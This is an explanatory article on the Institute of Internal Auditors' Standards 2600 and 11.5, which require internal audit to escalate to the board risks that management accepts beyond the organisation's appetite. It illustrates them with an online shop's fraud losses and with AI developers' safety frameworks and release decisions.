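# Internal audit's duty to tell the board when management accepts too much risk

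## Internal audit, the board and the acceptance of risk

An internal audit function is the group of employees or contractors who independently assess an organisation's governance, risk management and controls. Its head is the chief audit executive, whatever the job title, and it reports to the board, which here means the directors or a committee of them such as the audit committee. Occasionally the auditors conclude that executives are carrying more risk than the organisation allows and do not intend to reduce it. The standards of the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international body, then require the chief audit executive to raise the matter with senior management, meaning the chief executive and the other top executives, and to take it to the board if they leave it unresolved.

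### What internal auditors do

Internal auditors work in separate assignments called engagements. Each one starts from criteria, which describe how the area ought to work, and the auditors then collect evidence of how it does work. A gap between the two is a finding. For example, if company policy requires two people to approve every payment above €10,000, the auditors check a sample of payments for the second approval. Managers answer a finding with a plan to close the gap, and the auditors later check whether they did. Under the IIA's *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024), the internal audit function needs unrestricted access to records, staff and premises, and its scope can include the accounts, cybersecurity and workplace safety. Internal auditors recommend and report, but they do not run the activities they examine, because they would then be judging their own work.

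An external auditor is an outside accounting firm that examines a company's annual financial statements and gives an opinion on them, chiefly for shareholders and others outside the company. Internal auditors serve the board and management, examine far more than the accounts, and write reports that normally stay inside the company. The work is still internal audit if the company contracts the whole function out to an accounting firm, and the chief audit executive still answers to the board.

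A safety team at an AI developer tests the model itself, for instance to see whether it would help someone build a weapon or whether users can get round its safeguards. Internal auditors would examine the process around those tests. They would ask whether the team ran the tests called for by the company's safety framework (its published policy on which capabilities and test results require which safeguards), whether the results reached the people who decided on the release, and whether the promised safeguards were working on launch day. Auditors don't have to repeat the tests, but they must be able to tell a weak test from a sound one. The IIA allows them to take on only work for which they have or can obtain the competence, and suggests hiring outside specialists where the audit function lacks it.

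The IIA arranges these roles in its Three Lines Model, which sets out who does what about risk. Suppose a developer with all three lines is about to release a model. The first line is the product team, which builds and ships the model. One of its managers is the risk owner, the person responsible for the area in which the risk arises. The second line is the safety and risk staff, who test, advise, monitor and challenge the product team. The third line is the internal auditors, who examine the work of the other two and report to the board, which oversees all three. The version of the Three Lines Model that the IIA replaced in July 2026 classed second-line staff as part of management and "never fully independent" of it, even where they report directly to the board, because their testing and advice feed into management's decisions. By that reasoning, a head of safety who attends board meetings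 is still on the second line. According to the IIA's *Statements of Position*, internal audit remains the independent third line in the new version.

### Accepting a risk

The IIA's glossary defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives. Inherent risk is the risk that would exist if management did nothing about it, and residual risk is the part that remains after management has acted.

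Suppose an online shop sells €20 million of goods a year. Without any checks, fraudulent card payments would cost it 2% of sales, or €400,000, which is the inherent risk. Expected loss is a crude measure of risk because it hides rare disasters, but it will do here. Screening software reduces the loss to 0.4% of sales, or €80,000, which is the residual risk. The head of payments could go further and have staff check every order by hand, but that would cost €150,000 a year, nearly twice the remaining loss, and honest customers would wait longer for their parcels. She therefore accepts the residual risk.

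A manager does nothing improper simply by accepting a risk. Every business carries risks it could have reduced further, and it is management's job to decide whether a further reduction is worthwhile. The manager who owns a risk knows the consequences of reducing it or accepting it better than an auditor does.

A manager's freedom to accept risk has limits, which the profession describes with two easily confused terms. Risk appetite is the types and amount of risk that an organisation is willing to take in pursuit of its aims. A shop's board might be willing to lose some money to fraud for the sake of a fast checkout, but unwilling to store customers' card numbers unprotected, whatever the saving. Risk tolerance is narrower. It is the variation in performance around an objective that the organisation will accept. If the shop aims to hold fraud losses at 0.4% of sales and the board will accept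 up to 0.5% in a given quarter, the tolerance is 0.1 percentage points. In the Three Lines Model the board determines the appetite, so a manager who goes beyond it is taking risk that the board has not authorised.

Suppose the shop then opens in a new country and fraud losses climb to 1.1% of sales. The head of payments agrees with the auditors to tighten the screening rules by March. In March she moves the date to June, and in June to the autumn. She has never signed anything accepting the higher losses, and she might sincerely deny that she accepted them. The IIA's glossary doesn't define risk acceptance. However, its guidance on Standard 11.5, which contains the duty to tell the board, gives insufficient progress on such a plan as a reason a chief audit executive may conclude that management has accepted too much risk. Risk acceptance, then, is a decision to carry a risk without reducing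 it further, whether managers state the decision or only show it by doing nothing.

The board may hear little of this. Directors typically meet a few times a year and depend on what other people tell them. The IIA's Three Lines paper describes the normal arrangement, in which the board delegates to management, and management reports back on results and risk, usually through the chief executive. In the shop, the people who let the fraud problem run also write the paragraph about fraud in the board papers. They might write "screening upgrade under way", which is true but doesn't tell the board what they have allowed. A manager who thinks a risk is worth taking will easily think it isn't worth the directors' time, and one whose bonus depends on the new market has a further reason to think so. The same holds for a model release if the executives who want to launch also summarise the test results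 for the board.

Sometimes the filtering is deliberate. The IIA's *Chief Audit Executive's Guide to Domain III* (2024) warns that when senior management restricts auditors' access to information, the executives may be worried about a particular risk and not want the board to know.

### Two reporting lines

The profession addresses this by giving the chief audit executive two reporting lines. The functional line runs to the board, which approves the function's charter (the document that sets out its authority and scope), work plan and budget. The administrative line runs to an executive, who handles everyday matters such as expenses and personnel. The IIA prefers that this executive be the chief executive, because a high position helps the chief audit executive challenge other managers. Reporting to another senior officer can work with safeguards, but it creates awkward cases, such as the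 IIA's example of a chief audit executive who reports to the chief financial officer and audits the treasury, which that officer runs.

Standard 7.1, on organisational independence, lists what the board does to make internal audit's reporting line to it more than a formality. The board authorises the appointment and removal of the chief audit executive. It also provides opportunities to discuss significant and sensitive matters, including in meetings without senior management. Under the IIA's guidance, these meetings should take place at least once a year and preferably every quarter. The board also requires that the chief audit executive rank high enough to take matters to senior management and, when necessary, to the board. It has less control over the chief audit executive's pay and performance reviews, on which it only gives its views to senior management.

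Reporting an accepted risk depends on these arrangements because the report is nearly always about executives on the other reporting line. Suppose the shop's chief audit executive has to tell the directors that the chief executive knows of a fraud loss at more than twice the limit and has let it stand. If the chief executive can dismiss her alone, she risks her job by speaking, and her staff know it. If she never sees the directors without the executives in the room, she has to contradict her boss in front of him, at a meeting whose agenda he may have drawn up. The IIA similarly says that where senior management could remove the chief audit executive without the board, people may come to think that she reports to the board "in form but not substance".

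Chambers (2021), in *Are Boards Negligent When Internal Audit Heads Are Hired and Fired?*, wrote that chief audit executives with a strong functional reporting line to the board are less likely to give in to undue influence from management, and that without such a line, management can very easily limit internal audit's scope. He was the IIA's president at the time, so he wrote as an insider with long experience and a stake in the arrangement.

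The separation is often less clear than the scheme suggests. In some countries the chief executive may sit on the board or even chair it, and a chief executive who is also the chair has to be left out of the private meeting. Some organisations have no board. In the IIA's definition, "board" then means whoever governs at the highest level, which can be the head of the organisation or senior management, so both reporting lines may lead to the same person or group.

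The IIA (2026) reports from its North American survey that 34% of chief audit executives were also responsible in 2025 for enterprise risk management, the organisation-wide process of identifying and handling risks. Someone in that position works on the second and third lines at once, and is badly placed to tell the board that the risk process failed. The Standards permit the combination, but the charter must record the extra role and its safeguards. If the area is subject to internal audit, assurance on it must come from elsewhere, for example from an outside provider that reports independently to the board. When the extra role is temporary, an independent third party must continue to provide that assurance for 12 months after it ends.

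### The standing of the Standards

The International Internal Audit Standards Board, part of the IIA, maintains the Standards, and a separate oversight council supervises that work. The IIA published the present edition on 9 January 2024, and it took effect a year later. An organisation that sets up a new internal audit function has one year from then to conform. The Standards apply to anyone who provides internal audit services, in any country and sector, as an employee or as a contractor. They use "must" for an unconditional requirement, "should" for a preferred practice and "may" for an optional one.

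The Standards are professional rules, and a company does not break the law merely because its auditors ignore them. Some jurisdictions and industries prescribe all or part of what an internal audit function does, and the charter must then include those legal requirements. Where a law forbids auditors to follow part of the Standards, they follow the law, conform with the rest and disclose the difference. Where no law requires internal auditors, a company may do without them, and then nobody has the duty to tell the board. The IIA describes internal auditing as a leading practice that not every organisation has to adopt, and this applies to AI developers too.

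Where an internal audit function exists, the main check on it is a quality review. The chief audit executive must arrange internal and external assessments and report the results to the board and senior management, along with any failure to conform to the Standards that affects the function's overall scope or operation. The limited enforcement of the Standards therefore depends on the same board that the duty is meant to inform.

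The Standards also do not bind the directors. Their requirements fall on the auditors, above all the chief audit executive. Standard 7.1 lists the board's role, including hiring and firing the chief audit executive and meeting with them privately, under "essential conditions". If a board declines one of these conditions, the chief audit executive must explain, with examples, what the internal audit function could lose, and should discuss alternatives that might achieve the same result. If they agree on a substitute, the chief audit executive must document it and the reasons for it. If they do not agree, the chief audit executive may conclude that the function cannot conform with the Standards. In that case, the IIA advises documenting why the board refused, showing the document to the board and senior management, and keeping it available for the outside assessor.

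## What Standard 2600 and Standard 11.5 require

The duty to tell the board was in the IIA's *Standard 2600*, "Communicating the Acceptance of Risks", until January 2025, when Standard 11.5, which has the same heading, replaced it. *New Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024), the accounting firm Grant Thornton's guide for chief audit executives, explains that auditors could still use the old edition in the year between the new standard's publication and its effective date. Both rules are only a few sentences long. The IIA issued Standard 2600 with a two-sentence official interpretation and published a longer implementation guide in 2016.

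| Clause | Standard 2600 (2017 text) | Standard 11.5 (2024 text) |
|---|---|---|
| General duty | None | The chief audit executive "must communicate unacceptable levels of risk" |
| Trigger | Management has accepted risk that, in the chief audit executive's judgement, "may be unacceptable to the organization" | Management has accepted risk that, in the chief audit executive's judgement, "exceeds the organization's risk appetite or risk tolerance" |
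| Senior management | The chief audit executive "must discuss the matter with senior management" | The matter "must be discussed with senior management" |
| Test for going further | In the chief audit executive's judgement, the matter "has not been resolved" | In the chief audit executive's judgement, it "has not been resolved by senior management" |
| Board | The chief audit executive must "communicate the matter to the board" | The matter "must be escalated to the board" |
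| Resolving the risk | Not the chief audit executive's responsibility (in the interpretation) | Not the chief audit executive's responsibility (in the requirements) |

The general duty at the top of Standard 11.5 is new. It doesn't specify a recipient or mention acceptance, so on its own it would cover even a risk that no manager knows about. The IIA attaches no separate procedure to it, and it is best read as an introduction to the sentences that follow. Standard 14.3 already requires auditors to document a serious risk that management has overlooked and communicate it as a finding.

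### The trigger

The duty begins when the chief audit executive concludes that management has accepted a higher level of risk than the organisation allows. A department head's decision counts, because the wording is "management", not "senior management".

Under both standards, the chief audit executive judges whether a risk is too high, but she measures it against what the organisation will accept. The IIA's 2016 guide gives the examples of a company that expands into a country with an unstable government, and one that puts a large sum into a product that will probably fail but would be very profitable if it succeeded. If the board wants to take such risks, neither standard obliges her to report them as excessive, even if she thinks both plans are reckless. Conversely, the online shop's chief audit executive may privately think that losing 1.1% of sales to fraud is worth it to enter a new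 country, but she has to raise the matter because the board's limit is 0.5%.

An auditor who thinks the board has set its risk limit too high can still tell the directors what she knows, because Standard 1.1 requires auditors to disclose material facts the organisation needs for well-informed decisions. The IIA kept this rule in the new edition despite objections recorded in its *Report on the Standard-setting and Public Comment Processes* (2024).

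The trigger changed in two ways, one narrowing it and the other widening it. It is narrower in doubtful cases. Under Standard 2600 the risk only had to be one that "may be" unacceptable, so a serious doubt was enough. Under Standard 11.5 the chief audit executive must conclude that the risk exceeds a limit. Suppose the shop's records from the new country are incomplete, and fraud there could be between 0.4% and 0.8% of sales. The old wording would have let her go to senior management straight away, but the new wording requires her to conclude first that the figure is above the 0.5% limit.

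The difference was smaller in practice, because the 2016 guide had already tightened the old wording. It described a risk so high that the organisation "would normally not tolerate it", and confined the standard to "highly significant risks". Standard 11.5 and its guidance contain no such restriction, so the new trigger is wider for small but certain breaches. Read literally, the standard covers a fraud rate of 0.52% against a limit of 0.5% if the head of payments has accepted it and won't change position, although few chief audit executives would take that to the board.

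### Firms with no written risk appetite

The change looks more serious for a firm that has never written down its risk appetite. Its executives could tell the chief audit executive that they haven't exceeded any limit because the firm never set one. A young AI developer would be in this position if its directors had never discussed how much risk of misuse they will tolerate.

The IIA's definitions give the executives little support, because they don't make risk appetite depend on a written document. In its guidance on Standard 11.5, the IIA expects the chief audit executive to learn what the organisation considers acceptable from discussions with the board and senior management, from other contacts and from audit results. The 2023 draft of that guidance referred to risks beyond the organisation's "stated risk tolerance", but the final version omits "stated".

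Some commenters on the draft objected that risk tolerance is often not objectively known. The IIA responded by adding "if established" to Standard 13.2, which covers the risk assessment for a single audit engagement, but not to Standard 11.5. The IIA therefore accepts that some organisations have no established tolerance, without exempting them from the duty to report.

For a firm without a written risk appetite, Standard 11.5 is in principle no narrower than Standard 2600, but a conclusion that management has accepted too much risk is harder to defend. Under Standard 2600, the chief audit executive could ask whether the organisation might find the risk unacceptable, which any director can answer. Now she has to work out the firm's limit, perhaps from earlier board decisions, and the executives can dispute it.

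Two other edits to the draft weaken their position. The trigger in the 2023 draft was risk tolerance alone, and the IIA added risk appetite in the final text. Tolerance fits risks measurable against a target. The shop board's refusal to store card numbers unprotected is a limit on a type of risk, so it belongs under appetite.

The draft glossary also described appetite as taking into account the risk that the organisation "consciously accepts" after balancing the costs and benefits of controls. Executives could have used that sentence to argue that any risk they knowingly accepted was within the appetite. The final glossary omits the sentence. The IIA explains only that it reviewed and edited its risk definitions after comments, so it may have removed the sentence for other reasons.

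### The list of harms

Both versions of the guidance list harms such as damage to reputation, large fines, misstated accounts and fraud, but they present them differently. In 2016 the IIA listed them as risks to which the standard might apply. The 2023 draft gave them as examples of risks that might exceed the tolerance. The final text describes them as effects that may follow once a risk has exceeded the appetite.

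An auditor working from the 2016 guide could start with the list, where possible harm to people was a reason to ask whether Standard 2600 applied. Under the present guidance, the auditor has to establish separately that management has gone past a limit, because the severity of a possible harm doesn't show that.

The IIA also changed risks that "could harm people" to risks that could harm the organisation's employees or other stakeholders. The new wording probably still covers everyone, because the glossary includes the public among possible stakeholders.

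### Acceptance by delay

The IIA deals with unspoken acceptance of risk most directly in Standard 15.2, on following up audit findings. It requires the chief audit executive to determine whether senior management has accepted a risk beyond the tolerance "by delay or inaction". Standard 11.5 also covers insufficient progress with action plans, but only as guidance. The 2016 guide had already mentioned serious findings that managers had not corrected in time.

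When managers miss an agreed date, the auditors must obtain an explanation, document it and discuss the issue with the chief audit executive. At the shop, the head of payments promised tighter screening by March. If the software supplier delivered late and the new version will go live in two weeks, the chief audit executive could reasonably conclude that nobody has accepted the higher losses. If June also passes and losses are still at 1.1%, she has much less reason to conclude that.

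A missed deadline alone does not show that management has accepted too much risk. If fraud has meanwhile fallen to 0.45% of sales, the plan is overdue but the risk is back within the limit. Managers may also choose a different fix, and if the auditors agree that it is satisfactory, they track the new plan instead.

Standard 15.2 refers only to senior management and risk tolerance, while Standard 11.5 refers to management in general and includes risk appetite. A plan that stalls with a middle manager without the executives knowing therefore fits more easily under 11.5. This difference should rarely matter, because the IIA points readers of 15.2 to 11.5.

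A larger gap in the guidance on Standard 11.5 is that, according to the IIA, the requirements apply only when the chief audit executive cannot reach agreement with the managers responsible for the risk. The head of payments could therefore keep the matter from the executives and the board by agreeing to a new date every quarter. The chief audit executive can argue that insufficient progress shows the manager has accepted the risk, whatever the manager has agreed to. But the IIA doesn't indicate how many missed dates that takes, and a chief audit executive who wants to avoid a quarrel can always agree to another plan.

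### The meaning of "resolved"

If the chief audit executive concludes that management has accepted too much risk and the responsible managers won't agree to act, the matter must be discussed with senior management before it goes to the board, even if senior executives accepted the risk themselves. Standard 2600 required the chief audit executive to hold this discussion. Standard 11.5 requires only that the discussion take place, although its opening sentence still gives her the duty to communicate.

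The chief audit executive, not senior management, then determines whether management has resolved the matter. The Standards do not define "resolved". The IIA applies the word to "the matter" in the requirements and to "the risk" in the guidance.

The matter can be resolved even if the risk has not fallen. The executives might resolve it by showing that the auditors misread the data and that fraud in the new country is really 0.45% of sales. Or they might pay for the new screening software and set a date that the chief audit executive believes. That probably resolves the matter for the time being, even though losses will stay above the limit for some weeks, because the IIA treats an updated action plan as a proper outcome of the earlier talk with the responsible manager. If the executives then miss the new date, she has to reconsider.

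The chief executive might reply that he understands the risk and is comfortable with it. This doesn't resolve the matter, because the board sets the risk appetite and he has only confirmed that management is accepting more risk than the board allows.

### The step to the board

If the matter remains unresolved, the chief audit executive must take it to the board. Standard 2600 used the verb "communicate", and Standard 11.5 uses "escalate". A chief audit executive could perhaps have communicated a matter with a line in a quarterly report, but escalating it means giving an open question to people with the authority to settle it. In both versions of the guidance, the board decides how to address the concern with management.

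Under both versions, the chief audit executive is also not responsible for resolving the risk. The sentence stating this was part of the interpretation in the 2017 edition and is now among the requirements, but its force has hardly changed. The IIA's *Two-way Mapping* (2024), a clause-by-clause comparison of the two editions, lists interpretations among the mandatory contents of the old Standards. The new edition has no separate interpretations, so the IIA had to move the sentence or drop it. The rest of the old interpretation, on how auditors may come to notice an accepted risk, went into the guidance.

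The sentence keeps managers responsible for the risk and limits what the chief audit executive can be blamed for. If she has told the directors about the fraud losses and they do nothing, she has still met the requirement in Standard 11.5, even though the losses continue.

### "Must", "should" and "may"

The mandatory part of Standard 11.5 is four sentences long, and the IIA's *Condensed Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024) includes only that part. The standard requires communicating unacceptable risk, discussing it with senior management, and escalating it to the board if senior management doesn't resolve it.

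Much of what makes the rule workable is recommended rather than required. The chief audit executive should speak to the managers responsible for the risk before she takes it to anyone above them. She should also have a procedure for recording the discussions, including the risk, the reason for concern, management's reason for not acting, the date, and the name of the person responsible for accepting the risk. The name matters most in a case like the shop's, where nobody has signed anything. Without it, the directors may learn that "the business" has accepted a risk but not whom to question.

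The Standards allow, but don't require, the board and the chief audit executive to agree on a method in advance, including how quickly she will report and whether she will consult the company's lawyers.

The meaning of "should" has also weakened. In the 2017 edition it meant that the IIA expected auditors to comply unless, in their professional judgement, circumstances justified a departure. In the 2024 edition it marks only a preferred practice. An auditor trained on the old edition could easily read these recommendations as almost mandatory. Some commenters worried that the outside assessors who review audit functions would treat the guidance as binding, and the IIA added an explanation of the difference between requirements and guidance.

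The guidance also limits the rule to cases where the auditor and the responsible manager cannot agree. This is odd, because the guidance is not mandatory and the rule it restricts is a "must". A strict reader could argue that the chief audit executive must discuss the risk with senior management as soon as she reaches her conclusion, whatever the manager has promised. The IIA evidently means otherwise, but a reader of the condensed edition would not see the restriction.

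### Comments on the 2023 draft

The IIA put its draft out for comment from March to June 2023 and received more than 60 letters and 1,612 completed surveys, which contained almost 19,000 comments. It grouped the comments into 12 major and 36 additional themes, none of which is about Standard 11.5, though the complaint about unknown risk tolerance is relevant to it. Seventy-eight percent of respondents agreed with the part of the draft on managing the internal audit function, which contains Standard 11.5.

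This is weak evidence that auditors were content with the duty. Only 10 of the survey's 401 questions were compulsory, and the questions on individual standards drew far fewer answers. Standard 11.3, on communicating results, drew 191 answers, and 32% of those respondents disagreed with its requirements. Commenters focused mostly on rules that affect everyday work, such as ratings for findings and the cost of external assessments. A rule that a chief audit executive may use once in several years was unlikely to draw as much comment.

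The IIA did not hold a second consultation on the revised text, reasoning that the final version had no new content and was no stricter than the draft. That isn't quite right for Standard 11.5, because adding risk appetite to the trigger widened the duty, but one added term would hardly have justified another consultation. In *A really concise version of the IIA's new Global Internal Audit Standards*, Marks (2024) called the final Standards as a whole "1,000% better" than the draft but said they still had important flaws.

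### No veto, deadline or outside route

Standard 11.5 doesn't let the chief audit executive veto a decision, and it doesn't suspend the decision while she reports. Suppose an AI developer plans to release a model on Thursday and the board next meets in three weeks. The executives can still release it on Thursday without breaching the Standards, which bind auditors, not executives.

Standard 11.5 also sets no deadline. Standard 11.4 requires the chief audit executive to correct a significant error in an audit report "promptly", but Standard 11.5 has no equivalent word. The 2016 guide left the chief audit executive to judge how quickly to report, based on the nature and urgency of the issue and its possible consequences. The present guidance adds only that an organisation's own procedures may cover timing. A chief audit executive who holds back a serious matter until the next quarterly meeting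 may be failing the board, but it would be hard to show that she had broken Standard 11.5.

The standards require escalation only as far as the board. The 2023 draft included a note for public bodies that regulations may also require the chief audit executive to notify an outside funding authority. The IIA later moved its public-sector notes out of the individual standards and into a separate section. Even in the draft, the duty to notify an outsider came from regulations. In a private company too, any duty or right to inform a regulator has to come from the law or some other rule.

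## Deciding whether an accepted risk is too high

Under Standard 11.5, the chief audit executive decides whether an accepted risk exceeds the organisation's appetite or tolerance. The IIA gives no formula for this, and the executive needs something to compare the risk with. A written limit is the easiest to defend. If there is no written limit, or it doesn't settle the case, the executive can look at earlier board decisions, the law, and what the organisation would normally refuse to tolerate.

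### The possible yardsticks

Executives can't easily dispute what the organisation allows when the limit is in writing. If the shop's board has recorded a ceiling of 0.5% of sales in its minutes, they can only dispute how much fraud there is. The IIA's *Communicating Results of Internal Audit Services*, a guide to rating and reporting audit findings, tells auditors to use the criteria set by the board or senior management if those are adequate, and otherwise to work with the board or senior management on better ones. For Standard 11.5, it also matters who set the limit, because the board decides the risk appetite. A policy written by the head of payments that allows losses of 2% of sales doesn't change the board's 0.5% ceiling.

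Past board decisions show how the directors handled real cases with money at stake. Suppose the shop's board refused two years ago to enter a market because the forecast fraud rate was 0.9%. That refusal is more informative than a statement of "low appetite for fraud" in the annual report. But the margins in that market may have been thinner than in the current case, or half the directors may have left since. A past decision is a good guide only if the minutes give the reason for it.

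AI developers set precedents too. In its November 2026 post *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI gives GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model it held back because the model needed more time to meet its safety standards. An auditor could ask why a later model with the same gap should be released. But if executives made the earlier decision without the directors, it shows what management found unacceptable then, and the board's limit may be different.

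The law is the one limit on risk that the board can't change, because directors have no power to authorise an offence. The IIA's guide lists a violation of law or regulation among its examples of unacceptable risk. A board can still accept some legal risk. Any firm that holds customer data, for example, runs some chance of breaking a privacy rule, and its board knows this. But the board can't accept a plan that is certain to break the rule.

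If none of these settles the question, the chief audit executive has to judge whether the organisation would normally not tolerate the risk, to use the IIA's wording from 2016. The newer guide supports this to some extent, because it allows that people in an organisation may generally understand its appetite even if nobody has documented it. She can test that understanding by asking whether a director would be surprised to hear that management had accepted the risk. She has to be careful not to present her own caution as the organisation's. Executives can also mistake habit for tolerance. If the shop has lost 1.1% of sales to fraud for two years, the head of payments may call that normal, but directors who never heard about the losses have not tolerated them.

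The standards for judging a risk can conflict. The law overrides any limit the board has written. A recent, well-informed board decision should override an older document. If the directors approved the new country on a forecast of 0.8% fraud in the first year, 0.8% is the limit there for that year, even if the general policy sets a different one. A general understanding comes last, because it is the easiest to dispute.

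### A safety framework as a written limit

Few AI developers publish anything called a risk appetite, but a safety framework serves much the same purpose. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that speed up AI research. It concerns "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI describes a High and a Critical level of capability in each area. In biology, for example, a model is at the High level if it can meaningfully help people with only basic training create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI commits not to release such a model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

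These thresholds measure what a model can do, not the risk of releasing it. The company breaches its limit if it releases a High-level model without sufficient safeguards, but reaching that level is not itself a breach. An auditor therefore has to establish both whether the model crossed the threshold and whether the safeguards are sufficient.

The framework creates records that help with both. Automated tests have preset scores that indicate a model may have reached a threshold, and staff compile the results in a Capabilities Report. A Safeguards Report describes how severe harm could occur, the evidence that each safeguard works, the residual risk and any notable limitations of the information. Both reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders that makes recommendations on releases. If the company released a model at the High level with no Safeguards Report, an auditor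 could establish the breach without knowing any biology.

OpenAI also has a *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. Under it, the company does not deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds measures that reduce the risk sufficiently. The company also records why it considers the risk acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning may fail. After the release, an auditor can check whether that reasoning still holds. For example, if it relies on staff catching misuse within an hour and the company then halves the monitoring team, management may now be carrying a risk that nobody has justified.

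The two documents also set different levels of severity. The *Frontier Governance Framework* covers risks that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A model that could help someone kill 200 people in one attack would fall within that scope but well below the *Preparedness Framework*'s threshold for severe harm. An auditor who read only the *Preparedness Framework*, the better-known of the two, could wrongly conclude that OpenAI has no limit for such a case.

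#### Vague thresholds

OpenAI does not quantify "sufficiently minimize", or the "acceptable levels" in its second document. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, ailabwatch found the 2025 version better organised than its predecessor but objected that the sections on safeguards generally give no level of assurance, so the document commits OpenAI to little. If testers get past a model's refusals in one attempt out of 200, the product team can call that sufficient and the safety staff can call it insufficient, both citing the same sentence. This makes it much harder for an auditor to show that a safeguard is too weak than to show that the company skipped a step.

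Standard 11.5 no longer lets the chief audit executive act on a mere doubt, but in one respect the wording makes her task easier. OpenAI writes that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, as it did with Astra. On 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity, and on 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it placed the model at that level. Where a company treats a threshold as crossed because it cannot rule this out, the chief audit executive only has to establish that doubt. The executives could reply that OpenAI describes this as a cautious practice in some past cases and has not made it a rule for every model.

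#### Risks that the framework does not name

OpenAI tracks a risk in the *Preparedness Framework* only if it meets five criteria. One is that the harm is immediate or irreparable, which excludes slow, repairable damage, however large. Another is that the harm was not already possible with older tools. The 2025 revision also removed persuasion. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would instead handle it through its terms of service, with restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and by monitoring use after release.

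The *Frontier Governance Framework* includes harmful manipulation, such as influence operations and election interference. But OpenAI calls its approach to these risks exploratory and sets no levels for them like those it has for cyberattacks. It argues that monitoring a released model deals with these risks better than testing beforehand. That may be right, but it leaves an auditor with no level to compare a model with at release.

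If the directors never considered a risk, they can't have set an appetite for it, so executives can't treat its absence from the framework as the company's decision to live with it. The chief audit executive then has to use the other criteria or, preferably, ask the board what the limit is before a release depends on the answer.

#### Clauses that allow exceptions

The *Preparedness Framework* lets OpenAI lower its required safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened. It must also judge that lowering the safeguards doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

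If the board has accepted the framework, the exception is part of the limit, and a release that meets its conditions does not exceed the limit. The exception makes the limit looser, but an auditor can check most of the conditions. If the public acknowledgement or the evidence about the rival is missing, the executives can't rely on the exception. The condition about overall risk is harder to check because it is as vague as "sufficiently minimize".

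At the Critical level, OpenAI is to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI writes that standard itself, so it can end the halt by finishing a document. In August 2026, after the Astra results, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and was preparing another version of the framework. An auditor would check whether OpenAI specified the standard before work on the model continued, who approved it, and whether anyone compared the actual safeguards with it.

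### When the company rewrites the limit

Anthropic (2026) describes its safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, as voluntary. The company had pledged in it to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the 2025 edition, it could release a model that had passed a capability threshold only after putting stricter safeguards in place. However, if it couldn't do so immediately, it undertook to reduce the interim risk to "acceptable levels" until it could.

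Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped the pledge to pause. Semafor (2026), in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. If Anthropic kept developing a model that needed safeguards that weren't ready, an auditor there could have pointed to the pledge in January 2026, but in March she would first have had to establish whether the company had a significant lead. That depends partly on rivals' unreleased models, which neither she nor the executives can see.

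The main argument for the change is that a company that pauses alone may only let a less careful one get ahead. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report from December, OpenAI says that it lost ground to competitors by pausing the training of its most capable models, and that it decided to pause without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. The argument against the change is that competitive pressure is the most likely reason for releasing a model too early, so a limit that gives way under that pressure would fail when the company most needs it.

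Anthropic may also have had trouble applying its old limits. *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap*, a short news item, quotes the company as finding its capability thresholds "far more ambiguous" than expected. Version 3.0 provides for Risk Reports and outside reviewers of them, which gives an auditor better evidence about the risk but a less definite limit to compare it with. The policy also keeps changing, and had reached version 3.4 by 8 July.

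For Standard 11.5, a rewrite of the risk appetite counts if the directors approved it and understood what they were giving up. The chief audit executive then has to measure against the new limit. If executives changed the limit on their own, the old one still applies, because they had no authority to change it.

In practice, it may be unclear whether directors have accepted a change. At OpenAI, material updates to the *Frontier Governance Framework* go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of the company's Irish subsidiary "for oversight", and the company publishes the changes and its reasons within 30 days. Directors who saw the reasons and raised no objection have probably accepted the change, but because oversight is weaker than approval, an auditor should still look for a record that they discussed it.

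If executives release a model on Monday that exceeds the board's risk limit, and the board loosens the limit on Thursday, the release still exceeded the limit in force at the time. Internal audit should tell the directors, who may have thought they were only making a rule for future models when they were also excusing a past release.

An auditor should also check whether a revised policy is looser than the old one. Fortune reported that OpenAI had committed not to release any model above "medium risk", and that under its 2025 revision it would consider releasing "high risk" models after taking appropriate steps to reduce the danger. The old and new levels are hard to compare, however, because the same revision changed how OpenAI measures safeguards. It used to rerun its capability tests on the model with safeguards in place, and now it assesses each safeguard separately. The auditor would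 do better to take one actual model and work out whether the company could have released it under each version.

### Harm to people outside the company

Standard 11.5 refers to the organisation's own risk appetite, although other people may bear the harm. Suppose a developer worth $10 billion is considering a release that would earn it $50 million and carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster costing $100 billion. The company can't lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is 0.1% of $10 billion, or $10 million, and the release looks profitable. The total expected harm is 0.1% of $100 billion, or $100 million. That is twice what the company would earn, and most of it would fall on people who had no part in the decision. The calculation leaves out what users gain from the model, which might make the total benefits exceed the expected harm.

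If the board sees these figures and approves the release, management has not exceeded the board's risk appetite, and the chief audit executive has nothing to escalate under Standard 11.5.

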